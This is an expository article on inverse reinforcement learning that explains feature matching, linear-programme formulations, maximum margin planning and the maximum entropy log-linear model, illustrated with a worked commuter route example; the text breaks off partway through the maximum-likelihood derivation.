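# Maximum entropy and log-linear reward models in inverse reinforcement learning, and when they can be computed

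## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives a number to every situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes this function down and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Often, though, nobody can write it down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, the gap to the car ahead, the choice of lane and much else. Showing someone how to drive is easier than putting numbers on these trade-offs, which Abbeel and Ng doubted they could do confidently even though they were competent drivers.

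In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell solved a version of the problem by linear programming. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures side by side. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues estimated a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips in Google Maps data.

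The most widely used family of methods treats behaviour as partly random and assumes that the log-probability of a course of action is linear in its reward. The analyst then picks the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. This raises three separate questions: whether the fitting problem has a convenient mathematical form, how much computation it takes, and whether the fitted reward is the person's actual reward. People often confuse these questions, partly because the small examples in textbooks both have a convenient form and take little computation.

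### Sequential choice

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of someone making choices in sequence. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state, a reward r(s,a) for each step and, usually, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. For a driver, the state might be the current stretch of road and the action the turn at the next junction. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward, Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ). An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

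In the inverse problem the analyst knows everything in the MDP except r, and has a set of trajectories from a person whom the literature calls the expert, even when that person is an ordinary commuter. To make progress the analyst usually describes each step by a list of known numbers f(s,a), the features, and supposes that the reward is a weighted sum of them: r(s,a) = θ·f(s,a), with the reward weights θ unknown. Expected return then simplifies:

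E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ θ·f(sₜ,aₜ)] = θ·E[Σ γᵗ f(sₜ,aₜ)] = θ·F(π)

The weights can be moved outside the expectation because they are the same at every step and on every trajectory. The remaining term, F(π), is the feature expectation, which is the average discounted total of each feature when someone follows π. With ten features, ten numbers determine the expected return of any policy, however complicated. The analyst estimates the expert's F by adding up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging over trajectories.

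Abbeel and Ng used this to show that if two policies have feature expectations within ε of each other, and the weight vector θ has length at most 1, then the policies' expected returns differ by at most ε. The bound holds for every such θ, so a learner who matches the expert's feature expectation does about as well as the expert without knowing the expert's θ.

The occupancy measure μ(s,a) is the expected (discounted) number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. It describes behaviour in more detail than the feature expectation, which is the sum of μ(s,a) f(s,a) over all states and actions. Expected return is the sum of μ(s,a) r(s,a). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write return this way for processes with a fixed number of steps and possibly infinite sets of states. This formula for return doesn't use features, so it also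 covers rewards that are not linear in them.

A reward that is linear in θ can still be nonlinear in the state, because the features themselves can be nonlinear. A feature can be the square of a speed, or an indicator that equals 1 in one region of a map and 0 elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid with 64 such indicators, one for each 16 by 16 block of cells. With one indicator for every state-action pair, any reward can be written in linear form. The main restriction is that the analyst fixes the features beforehand and learns only their weights.

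### Three routes

Suppose commuters can take three routes between the same two points. The first takes 10 minutes and has one toll. The second and third have no tolls and take 14 and 20 minutes respectively.

| Route | Minutes | Tolls | Share of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road | 10 | 1 | 40% |
| Main road | 14 | 0 | 50% |
| Back road | 20 | 0 | 10% |

This is an MDP with one decision, deterministic outcomes and no discounting, so each route is a whole trajectory. The average driver spends 0.4×10 + 0.5×14 + 0.1×20 = 13 minutes and pays 0.4 tolls, so the observed feature expectation is (13, 0.4). The invented weights θ = (−1, −5), which make a toll as bad as five minutes of travel, illustrate the identity above. With these weights, the routes have rewards of −15, −14 and −20, and the average over drivers is −15. Applying the weights directly to the feature expectation gives the same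 value, −1×13 − 5×0.4 = −15.

With three routes, the two feature averages also determine the three shares, because the shares must add to one. With a fourth route, the averages no longer determine the shares. In a real road network, an enormous number of route mixtures have the same average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) considered this a defect of feature matching on its own in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

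### Why the inverse problem is ill-posed

The obvious formulation of the inverse problem, finding a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, always has a useless solution. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has return zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many others that fit. Suppose all the commuters took the main road. That choice is optimal if minutes have a negative weight and the toll is at least as bad as the four minutes it saves, so the toll could be as bad as five minutes or five hundred. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the established term "feasible set" for all the rewards that fit. The difficulty extends beyond sequential choice. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places IRL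 within inverse optimisation, the general task of inferring an objective from decisions, and treats the multiplicity of objectives as the central issue there too.

The actual commuters create the opposite problem. They use all three routes, so if they share one θ and all choose optimally, the three routes must have equal reward. The main road and the back road differ only in minutes, so the weight on minutes must be zero. The toll road can then tie with the other two only if the weight on tolls is also zero. The only linear reward that makes every driver's choice optimal is therefore useless, because it gives every route the same value.

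An analyst with real data needs to explain why people with the same reward do different things. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the differences to noise and imperfection in the behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, economists prefer to say that people see things the analyst does not, so an optimal choice looks random from outside. Under either explanation, the model has to assign probabilities to what people do.

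### Likelihood

The likelihood of θ is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to the choices people made. Maximum likelihood means choosing the θ that maximizes this probability. Analysts work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns a product over drivers into a sum and is largest at the same θ.

In a log-linear model the probability of route i is

p(i) = exp(θ·fᵢ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σⱼ exp(θ·fⱼ)

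Z(θ), the partition function, is the number that makes the probabilities add to one. Ziebart and colleagues reached this form from a principle about entropy; for now it is enough that higher reward means higher probability and equal rewards mean equal probabilities. Taking logarithms and averaging over the drivers gives

average log-likelihood = θ·(13, 0.4) − log Z(θ)

The log-likelihood depends on the data only through the observed feature expectation. The zero reward also loses its privileged position, because it now makes a definite prediction, that one third of drivers take each route, which is wrong. Its average log-likelihood is −log 3, or about −1.10. The invented weights (−1, −5) do worse, at about −1.32, mainly because they give the back road a probability of 0.2% when 10% of drivers take it. Better weights than either exist, and the fitting problem is to find them.

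### Convex problems

A function g is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In symbols, g(αx + (1−α)y) ≤ αg(x) + (1−α)g(y) for every α between 0 and 1. A function is concave if its negative is convex, and a set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A convex programme minimises a convex function, or maximises a concave one, over a convex set.

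Linear programmes, which have a linear objective and linear constraints, are the simplest case. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the example of finding the cheapest basket of foods that supplies enough of every nutrient. Quadratic programmes have a convex quadratic objective instead. Small changes in the set-up can move an IRL method from one class to another. Abbeel and Ng's step for guessing the weights would have been a linear programme, but they bounded the Euclidean length of θ, which made it a quadratic one.

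Fitting the three routes is also a convex programme. The analyst maximises θ·(13, 0.4) − log Z(θ). The first term is linear in θ. log Z(θ) is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which Boyd and Vandenberghe prove is convex using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A linear function minus a convex one is concave, and maximising a concave function is a convex problem.

In a convex problem, every local optimum is global. Suppose θ is the best point in its neighbourhood but some distant θ′ is better. On the straight line from θ to θ′, convexity makes the objective at least as good as the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. Points on the line arbitrarily close to θ are therefore better than θ, which contradicts the assumption that θ is the best in its neighbourhood. So a solver that stops when it can't improve the objective locally has found a global optimum.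 Without convexity, the result of a local search can depend on where it started, and doesn't show how far it is from the best value. Methods that guarantee the global optimum of a general problem take time that grows exponentially with the problem's size in the worst case.

Two analysts with the same data and the same convex problem will thus agree on the best achievable likelihood, but not necessarily on θ. The optima form a convex set, as eCampusOntario's *Local and Global Optima in Convex Optimization* also shows, and that set can be a point, a line or a plane. Suppose an analyst of the three routes adds a feature "number of trips", equal to 1 on every route. Its weight multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels against Z(θ), so any value of the weight fits equally well. The set of optima can also be empty. If every driver had taken the main road, the likelihood would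 keep rising through the weights (−1, −5), (−10, −50), (−100, −500) and so on without reaching a maximum.

Convexity also depends on how the problem is formulated. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the environment is random, maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions is in general a non-convex problem in the reward, but a closely related problem, which coincides with it given unlimited data, is convex.

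### Convex and cheap

For a problem with n unknowns and m constraints, Boyd and Vandenberghe put the running time of a convex solver at roughly the largest of n³, n²m, and the time needed to evaluate the objective, the constraints, and their first and second derivatives. For the three routes, this computation is trivial because there are two unknowns and Z(θ) has three terms.

Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 road segments and only 22 features, so n was small but the number of routes was huge. A driver who passes 50 junctions with two ways onward at each has 2⁵⁰ possible routes, about a million billion, and Z(θ) has a term for every one. The logarithm of that sum is still convex, as it was with three terms, but nobody can compute the sum by listing the routes. Ziebart and colleagues pointed this out and then gave a recursion that avoids the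 list.

The number of states limits recursions over states. Rawat and Rust count about |A||S|² arithmetic operations for one round of the basic method of solving an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions, unless the problem has special structure. Many estimation methods solve the MDP again for each trial reward. If the state consists of d continuous quantities and the analyst divides each into N values, there are Nᵈ states, so twelve quantities at ten values each give 10¹² states.

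If a small neural network replaces the linear reward θ·f and the three routes stay the same, the likelihood still takes very little computation to evaluate, but it is generally no longer concave in the network's parameters.

### The true reward

A fit can be convex and take little compute, yet still return a reward that the expert does not have. The redundant "number of trips" feature is a harmless example. A worse problem arises if drivers like a back road for its view of a lake but scenery is not among the features. A solver still finds the θ that maximises the likelihood, but the weight on minutes then partly reflects the drivers' fondness for the view.

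Abbeel and Ng's guarantee concerns how well the learned policy performs on the expert's unknown reward, and they wrote that their algorithm need not recover that reward. According to the 2025 work on reward centroids, the expert's policy is compatible with a set of rewards, not just one, under the standard probabilistic models of behaviour as well as under strict optimality. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use two measures, one for how closely the fitted policy reproduces the expert's trajectories and another for the error in θ.

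Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be a misleading measure of error. Doubling a reward changes its values but leaves the optimal policy alone, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to quite different behaviour. Counting the states where the expert's policy and the learned policy disagree is little better, since one wrong action in a critical state may ruin the task. They favour the inverse learning error, the gap in value between the two policies when both are evaluated under the true reward. Researchers can compute this in simulations where they wrote the reward themselves, but not for real people such as commuters, whose true reward is unknown.

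## Linear programmes for an expert assumed optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the expert always acts optimally, so it does not need to model mistakes, and reduces the inverse problem to a linear programme. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, reworked that programme so that researchers without a background in optimisation can run it.

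### Optimality as a set of inequalities

Suppose an MDP has m states and k actions, and the reward depends only on the state, so r is a list of m unknown numbers. The analyst knows which action the expert takes in every state and relabels the actions so that a* is always the expert's choice. Row i of the matrix P_a gives the probability of each next state when action a is taken in state i.

Let v be the list of values, meaning the expected discounted return from each state under the expert's policy. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

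v = r + γP_a* v, so v = (I − γP_a*)⁻¹ r

I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists because γ is below 1. The policy is fixed here, so the inverse is also fixed and v is linear in r. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the optimal value is not linear in r because the best policy changes with r.

The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. An expert who took some other action a once, and then went back to the usual policy, would collect the same immediate reward, because that reward depends only on the current state. The departure pays only if it leads to better next states on average. Optimality therefore means that P_a* v ≥ P_a v in every state. Substituting for v gives Ng and Russell's condition:

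(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every a ≠ a*

These are m(k−1) linear inequalities in r. If the reward also depends on the action, each inequality gains a term for the difference in immediate reward but stays linear.

### Choosing one reward from many

Any constant reward satisfies the inequalities, so the analyst needs a rule for picking a more informative one. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that give the expert's action a* a large margin, which is the gap in each state between the expected next value under a* and under the best other action. The programme maximises the sum of the margins minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. This L1 penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. The programme also keeps every reward between −r_max and r_max.

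The margin is the smallest of several linear functions of r, and an absolute value is not linear either, but extra variables remove both difficulties. The full programme is:

maximise Σᵢ tᵢ − λ Σᵢ uᵢ

subject to

- tᵢ ≤ [(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹ r]ᵢ for every state i and every a ≠ a*
- (P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every a ≠ a*
- −uᵢ ≤ rᵢ ≤ uᵢ and −r_max ≤ rᵢ ≤ r_max for every state i

Optimisation raises tᵢ to the margin and lowers uᵢ to |rᵢ|. The objective and all the constraints are linear in (r, t, u), so the problem is a linear programme.

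A two-state example illustrates the programme. In state 1 the expert can stay or move to state 2, which is absorbing (no action leads out of it). The expert chooses to move, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In state 2 the expert collects r₂ at every step, so v₂ = r₂/(1 − 0.9) = 10r₂. In state 1 the expert collects r₁ and then moves, so v₁ = r₁ + 0.9 × 10r₂ = r₁ + 9r₂. Moving is optimal if v₂ ≥ v₁, which simplifies to r₂ ≥ r₁. In state 2 all actions have the same effect, so the inequality there is 0 ≥ 0.

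With rewards bounded by 1, the programme maximises (r₂ − r₁) − λ(|r₁| + |r₂|). Raising r₂ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the margin and λ to the penalty, as does lowering r₁ from 0 to −1. The optimal (r₁, r₂) is therefore (−1, 1) if λ is below 1 and (0, 0) if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every reward with r₁ between −1 and 0 and r₂ between 0 and 1 is optimal.

An expert whose true reward is (0.5, 0.6) would also leave state 1, and the programme would still return (−1, 1) or zero. The data imply only that r₂ ≥ r₁, and the programme chooses among the rewards that satisfy this using the analyst's preference for large margins. The bound determines the scale, because doubling r doubles the objective, and without a bound any reward with a positive objective could be scaled up without limit.

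Zhu and colleagues derive a general formula for the value of λ above which the zero reward is optimal, and suggest searching for a penalty just below that value to get the simplest nonzero reward. In the two-state case this threshold is 1, and a penalty just below it again gives (−1, 1), which is no sparser than the reward found without a penalty.

### A solver on a grid, and a commuter who goes home

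Zhu and colleagues wrote the programme in about thirty lines of code using CVXPY, a Python library that takes a convex problem in roughly its mathematical form and passes it to a solver. They tested it on a 16×16 grid with five actions (four directions and staying put) and a 10% chance that a move goes in a random direction. Given the optimal policy for all 256 cells, the solver took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means that the two are proportional, and the policies under the two rewards agreed in 94% of cells. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every cell, so the disagreements presumably come from ties between actions or from rounding.

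This result comes from one small environment with a perfectly optimal expert. Zhu and colleagues believe their method is much faster than others, which they say generally take minutes on a grid of this size, but they report no timings for those methods. They also describe most other IRL formulations as nonconvex, which is too sweeping because the likelihood for the three routes was concave.

The programme needs the expert's action in every state, but recorded trajectories seldom visit every state. Ng and Russell gave a separate version for sampled trajectories. It replaces the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

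Trajectories also bring a more serious problem, which can be seen with only two states. A commuter is either at home (state 1) or at work (state 2), and from each she can stay put or travel to the other. Her recorded trajectory goes from home to work and back. Leaving home is optimal only if r₂ ≥ r₁, and leaving work is optimal only if r₁ ≥ r₂. The two rewards must therefore be equal, which makes every margin zero, so with any positive penalty the solution is r = 0. She has good reasons for both trips, but they apply at different times of day, and the state doesn't include the time.

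Zhu and colleagues describe this collapse for experts who pursue conflicting subgoals in turn, which they say is common in behavioural experiments on animals. To avoid it, they cut the trajectory wherever the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each piece, with inequalities only for the states visited in that piece. They tested this on a simulated expert in a 48×48 grid with a single rewarded cell, which moved whenever the expert reached it. Over 2,022 actions and 48 changes of location, the method found every rewarded cell, matched 94% of the actions and took 432 milliseconds in total. However, they gave the solver the times of the changes. With real animals, an analyst would have to estimate those times first, and any errors would carry over into the rewards.

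### Matching features

An analyst who only wants to perform as well as the expert can drop the assumption of optimality. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying to maximise θ·f for known features, without necessarily succeeding. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectation F(π) is close to the expert's, F(E):

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectation.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
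3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward w·f, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies on the list has a feature expectation within ε of the expert's. To follow a mixture, the learner picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the guarantee described earlier, that the learner's expected return is within ε of the expert's. If the features don't quite capture the true reward, the extra loss is proportional to the largest error in approximating that reward.

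With k features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of order k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)). The number of states does not appear in this bound, but every round includes solving an MDP, and that does depend on the number of states. They also show that m recorded trajectories are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

For ten features, a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, the bound is about 12,000 trajectories. This is pessimistic, since a handful of trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's performance in their grid experiments.

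In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. The learned policies qualitatively reproduced all five, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The weights are harder to interpret, and the performance guarantee doesn't cover them. In one demonstration, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other traffic. The learned policy also stayed in the middle lane, but its weight was −0.51 for the right lane and −0.28 for the left, although the driver had used neither. Its weight on collisions was slightly positive.

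Matching features also does not always determine the behaviour. Suppose the commuters gain a fourth route, which takes 17 minutes and has no toll. Sending 40% of them down the toll road, 40% down the main road and 20% down the new route gives the same feature averages as the original shares, so both mixtures satisfy the guarantee equally well. The maximum entropy method chooses the most random of such mixtures.

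### A linear programme over behaviour

Abbeel and Ng suggested, at the end of their paper, that an algorithm might work directly with how often a policy visits each state and action. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, built one. Their unknown is the occupancy measure μ(s,a), and it must satisfy the Bellman flow constraints:

Σ_a μ(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} μ(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′), with μ(s,a) ≥ 0

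Here α(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The left side is the expected discounted number of visits to s, and the right side is the probability of starting in s plus the expected discounted number of arrivals. Every μ that satisfies these constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability μ(s,a)/Σ_a μ(s,a). A search over all policies therefore becomes a search over a set defined by linear constraints.

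Syed and colleagues assume that the true weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the analyst must know which direction of each feature is good. Their programme is:

maximise B subject to B ≤ Σ_{s,a} μ(s,a) fᵢ(s,a) − Fᵢ(E) for every feature i, and the flow constraints

B is the smallest improvement over the expert on any feature. The expert's own occupancy measure satisfies the constraints with B = 0, so apart from error in estimating F(E), the optimal B can't be negative. The resulting policy is therefore as good as the expert's or better for every admissible set of weights. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, by Syed and Schapire, is the source of this objective and describes a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an imagined opponent chooses the weights that are worst for that policy.

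In the commuter example, let the features be minutes and tolls with their signs reversed, since less of each is better. The programme's policy sends 28% of drivers down the toll road, 72% down the main road and none down the back road. This averages 12.88 minutes and 0.28 tolls, an improvement of 0.12 in each. The opponent's worst-case weights are 0.2 for minutes and 0.8 for tolls, which make a toll as bad as four minutes. These weights minimise the new policy's advantage, and the calculation gives no reason to treat them as an estimate of what drivers want. Measuring time in hours would change both the policy and the weights.

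An analyst who doesn't know whether higher values of a feature are better or worse can include each feature twice, once with its sign reversed. An improvement on one copy is then a loss on the other, so B can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only when the policy matches the expert's feature expectations exactly. The programme then matches features in a single step, without solving MDPs repeatedly.

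Syed and colleagues' linear programme took 1.46 seconds to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's on a 16×16 grid. On a 256×256 grid it took 589 seconds, while the fastest alternative, an iterative algorithm for the same objective, took 1,470. On a 48×48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear programme took 11 seconds and the iterative algorithm 1,128. The experts in these tests were optimal. To test experts who were not, Syed and colleagues simulated three drivers, each excellent on one feature and mediocre on the rest, and scored the learned policies on 10,000 random sets of feature weights.

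| Driver's strength | Driver's value | Linear programme | Iterative algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

The linear programme improved on all three drivers, but by much less than the iterative algorithm did, even though the two have the same theoretical guarantee. Syed and colleagues suggest that several policies tie on the worst-case objective and that the linear programme chooses badly among them.

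### Maximum margin planning

Robot designers often want to learn a reward because, unlike a policy for one map, it can be reused on new terrain. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learn reward weights from demonstrated paths on several maps. They look for the shortest weight vector w under which each demonstrated path beats every alternative by a margin that grows with the alternative's difference from the demonstration. This difference can be the number of places on the alternative path that the demonstrator didn't visit.

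Real demonstrations may not allow this, so a slack variable ζᵢ for each example lets the weights miss the margin at a price. For example i, with demonstrated features F(i), the constraint is

w·F(i) + ζᵢ ≥ max over policies π of [w·F(π) + loss(π, i)]

The objective is quadratic because it adds the squared length of w to a constant times the average slack. The right side of each constraint is the value of an MDP whose reward includes the loss. Ratliff and colleagues replace it with the linear inequalities that define a value function, one for every state and action. This gives a quadratic programme whose size grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and examples.

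If every commuter took the main road, a toll could be as bad as any number of minutes from four upwards. Maximum margin planning picks one value. With a loss of 1 for each wrong route and a large penalty on slack, the shortest weight vector has −1/6 per minute and −5/3 per toll, so a toll is as bad as ten minutes. The value of ten comes from the margin requirement and would change with a different loss.

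The method fails on the actual commuters, who split 40/50/10. Each driver is one example, and the penalty on slack is proportional to its size. Under the weights (−1/6, −5/3), main-road drivers need no slack and everyone else needs 2, for an average of 1. Under zero weights, everyone needs a slack of 1, so the average is the same but the weight vector is shorter. No small move away from zero reduces the average slack, so by convexity zero is the global optimum. Slack variables allow for occasional bad demonstrations, but here only half the drivers agree on a route.

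Maximum margin planning also shows how far apart convex and cheap can be. In *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning* (2006), the same three researchers call the size of the quadratic programme tractable, yet say that solving it directly with earlier methods would be intractable in practice. They move the constraints into the objective, which gives

average over i of {max over π of [w·F(π) + loss(π, i)] − w·F(i)} + (λ/2)‖w‖²

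This function is convex but has corners where it has no gradient, so the algorithm uses a subgradient instead, which is the slope of a line or plane that touches the function from below. It computes one by finding the best path under the current weights plus the loss, then subtracting the demonstrated features from that path's features. Each step then moves the weights towards the demonstration. Most of the computation in a step is one run of a planner per map, for which fast planners such as A* already exist. With steps that shrink over time, the method converges to the optimum, though slowly. With a small constant step, it quickly reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum and stays there.

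Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on example paths in one part of an overhead map and tested it in another. The planner kept to roads when the example paths did, and chose stealthier routes when the example paths were stealthier.

### Continuous spaces

A robot arm or a car has infinitely many states, so the matrices in Ng and Russell's condition no longer exist. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, derive a version that survives. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and treat both the cost c and a value function u as unknown. Define the gap

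g(s,a) = c(s,a) + γE[u(s′)] − u(s)

If u is the lowest achievable expected cost from each state, g(s,a) is the extra cost of taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. The expert is optimal exactly when some u makes g non-negative everywhere and zero on average over the expert's occupancy measure. Both conditions are linear in c and u together. They cover experts who randomise or whose choices depend on the past, whereas Ng and Russell's inequalities need an expert who takes one fixed action in each state. For such an expert in a finite MDP, the two formulations coincide.

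A constant cost still passes the test, so Kamoutsi and colleagues require the integral of g over all states and actions to equal 1, which excludes constants. They also let both conditions fail by up to ε and minimise ε. The expert is then within ε(2−γ)/(1−γ) of optimal under the recovered cost, or 11ε when γ = 0.9.

The problem still has infinitely many unknowns and constraints. Kamoutsi and colleagues restrict c and u to weighted sums of chosen basis functions, which leaves finitely many unknowns, and enforce g ≥ −ε only at N randomly sampled state-action pairs. This gives a finite convex programme. If the dynamics are smooth and the spaces are bounded, they can compute an N large enough that, with a chosen probability, the constraints nearly hold at every unsampled pair.

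The sample size N grows exponentially with the combined dimension d of states and actions, roughly as (1/tolerance)ᵈ. Halving the tolerance multiplies the sample by about 4 in two dimensions and by about 4,000 in twelve. Kamoutsi and colleagues consider the method attractive for small to medium-sized problems, and suggest that sampling where the expert goes might scale better. They read a large optimal ε as a sign that the analyst needs more basis functions. A suboptimal expert would also produce a large ε, so the analyst can't tell from ε alone which is the cause.

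In the commuter example, where a sum replaces the integral, the tolerance has to allow for some commuters choosing suboptimally. The solution that needs the least tolerance makes the toll road and the main road equally good, so a toll is as bad as four minutes of travel, and it treats the 10% who take the back road as choosing suboptimally.

### Why none of these is a likelihood model

A likelihood model has to give the probability of each choice under each candidate reward. The conditions of Ng and Russell and of Kamoutsi and colleagues only identify which actions are optimal. When the toll road and the main road tie, a 40/50 split of drivers satisfies these conditions as well as an 89/1 split does. Feature matching and the programme over occupancy measures do produce action probabilities, but these describe a policy for the learner to follow. Neither method uses them to calculate how probable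 the expert's record is under a given reward.

Maximum margin planning comes closest to the log-linear model. For a driver who took route i, its objective contains the slack maxⱼ [w·fⱼ + loss(j, i)] − w·fᵢ. The log-linear model's negative log-likelihood, log Σⱼ exp(θ·fⱼ) − θ·fᵢ, has the same form but uses a smoother function instead of the maximum. However, the slack is not a negative log-probability. At zero weights it is 1 for each of the three routes, so each would have probability exp(−1), about 0.37, and the three would add up to 1.10.

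Doubling a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so these methods need a bound, a normalisation or a required margin to fix the reward's size. In the log-linear model, however, doubling the weights (−1, −5) raises the predicted share of the main road from 73% to 88%. The scale describes how consistently people choose the better route, and an analyst can estimate it from their choices.

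## The maximum entropy distribution over trajectories

Matching features can leave a learner with many mixtures of routes that have the same feature averages, and the linear programmes do not assign a probability to the expert's behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues addressed both problems by applying the principle of maximum entropy, which comes from physics, to the choice of route.

### Jaynes's principle

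E. T. Jaynes introduced the principle of maximum entropy in 1957 in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*. He proposed that someone who knows only a few averages of an unknown distribution should choose, from all the distributions with those averages, the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n options are equally likely. Jaynes called this estimate "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* credits him with showing that the entropy of Boltzmann and Gibbs in thermodynamics and Shannon's entropy in information theory follow from the same logic.

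With only three routes, the two averages fix the shares, so the maximum entropy principle isn't needed. Adding the fourth route, which takes 17 minutes and has no toll, allows different mixtures with the same averages. All the mixtures below average 13 minutes and 0.4 tolls.

| Mixture | Toll road | Main road | New road | Back road | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 40% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0.943 |
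| Nobody on the back road | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 1.055 |
| Maximum entropy (rounded) | 40% | 43.7% | 12.7% | 3.7% | 1.111 |

If drivers kept using the old roads in the same proportions after the new road opened, the maximum entropy distribution would put an eighth of them on the new road, even though nobody took it. The distribution matches the average minutes and tolls, but it matches the share of drivers on each road only if minutes and tolls are all that matter to them. An analyst who saw everyone avoid the new road would have reason to look for a missing feature, such as potholes.

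### Solving the constrained problem

Ziebart and colleagues take the options to be whole paths. Let fᵢ be the total features of path i, pᵢ its probability, and F(E) the observed feature expectation. Assume that every action has a certain outcome, so that choosing actions amounts to choosing a path. The problem, which Ziebart and colleagues had already stated in an extended abstract in 2007, is:

maximise −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ subject to Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ = F(E) and Σᵢ pᵢ = 1

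Entropy is strictly concave in p and the constraints are linear, so this is a convex programme with exactly one solution. To find it, form the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective after multiplying it by an unknown number. The feature constraints get a vector of multipliers θ, and the constraint on the total gets a single multiplier ν:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ + θ·(Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ − F(E)) + ν(Σᵢ pᵢ − 1)

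Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

−log pᵢ − 1 + θ·fᵢ + ν = 0, so pᵢ = exp(θ·fᵢ) × exp(ν − 1)

The second factor is the same for every path. Since the probabilities add to one, it must equal 1/Z(θ), where Z(θ) is the partition function. Hence

P(path i) = exp(θ·fᵢ)/Z(θ)

This is the log-linear model. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.72. Exponentials are always positive, so the derivation needs no constraint to keep the probabilities positive. It also means that no finite θ can give a path zero probability, which is a problem for some data sets.

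The original problem contained no reward. The weights θ entered as Lagrange multipliers, and each one is the negative of the rate at which the maximum entropy changes as the required average of its feature increases. Treating θ as what the driver wants is a further assumption about people, which the derivation does not need.

The derivation depends on the list of paths. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, start from a default distribution q₀, the analyst's estimate before seeing any data. They look for the distribution closest to q₀ among those with the right averages. The solution is q₀(i) exp(θ·fᵢ)/Z(θ), where q₀ also weights each term in the sum for Z. Maximum entropy is the case in which q₀ is uniform over the outcomes the analyst has listed. Suppose the back road goes round a small park, and the analyst lists the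 two ways round as separate 20-minute routes. With the same traffic as before, the fitted travel-time equivalent of a toll falls from 4.8 minutes to 4.6.

### The same weights by maximum likelihood

For a fixed θ, the distribution that maximises L is the log-linear one. Its entropy is log Z(θ) − θ·F(θ), where F(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ is the model's feature expectation. Substituting this into L gives

log Z(θ) − θ·F(E)

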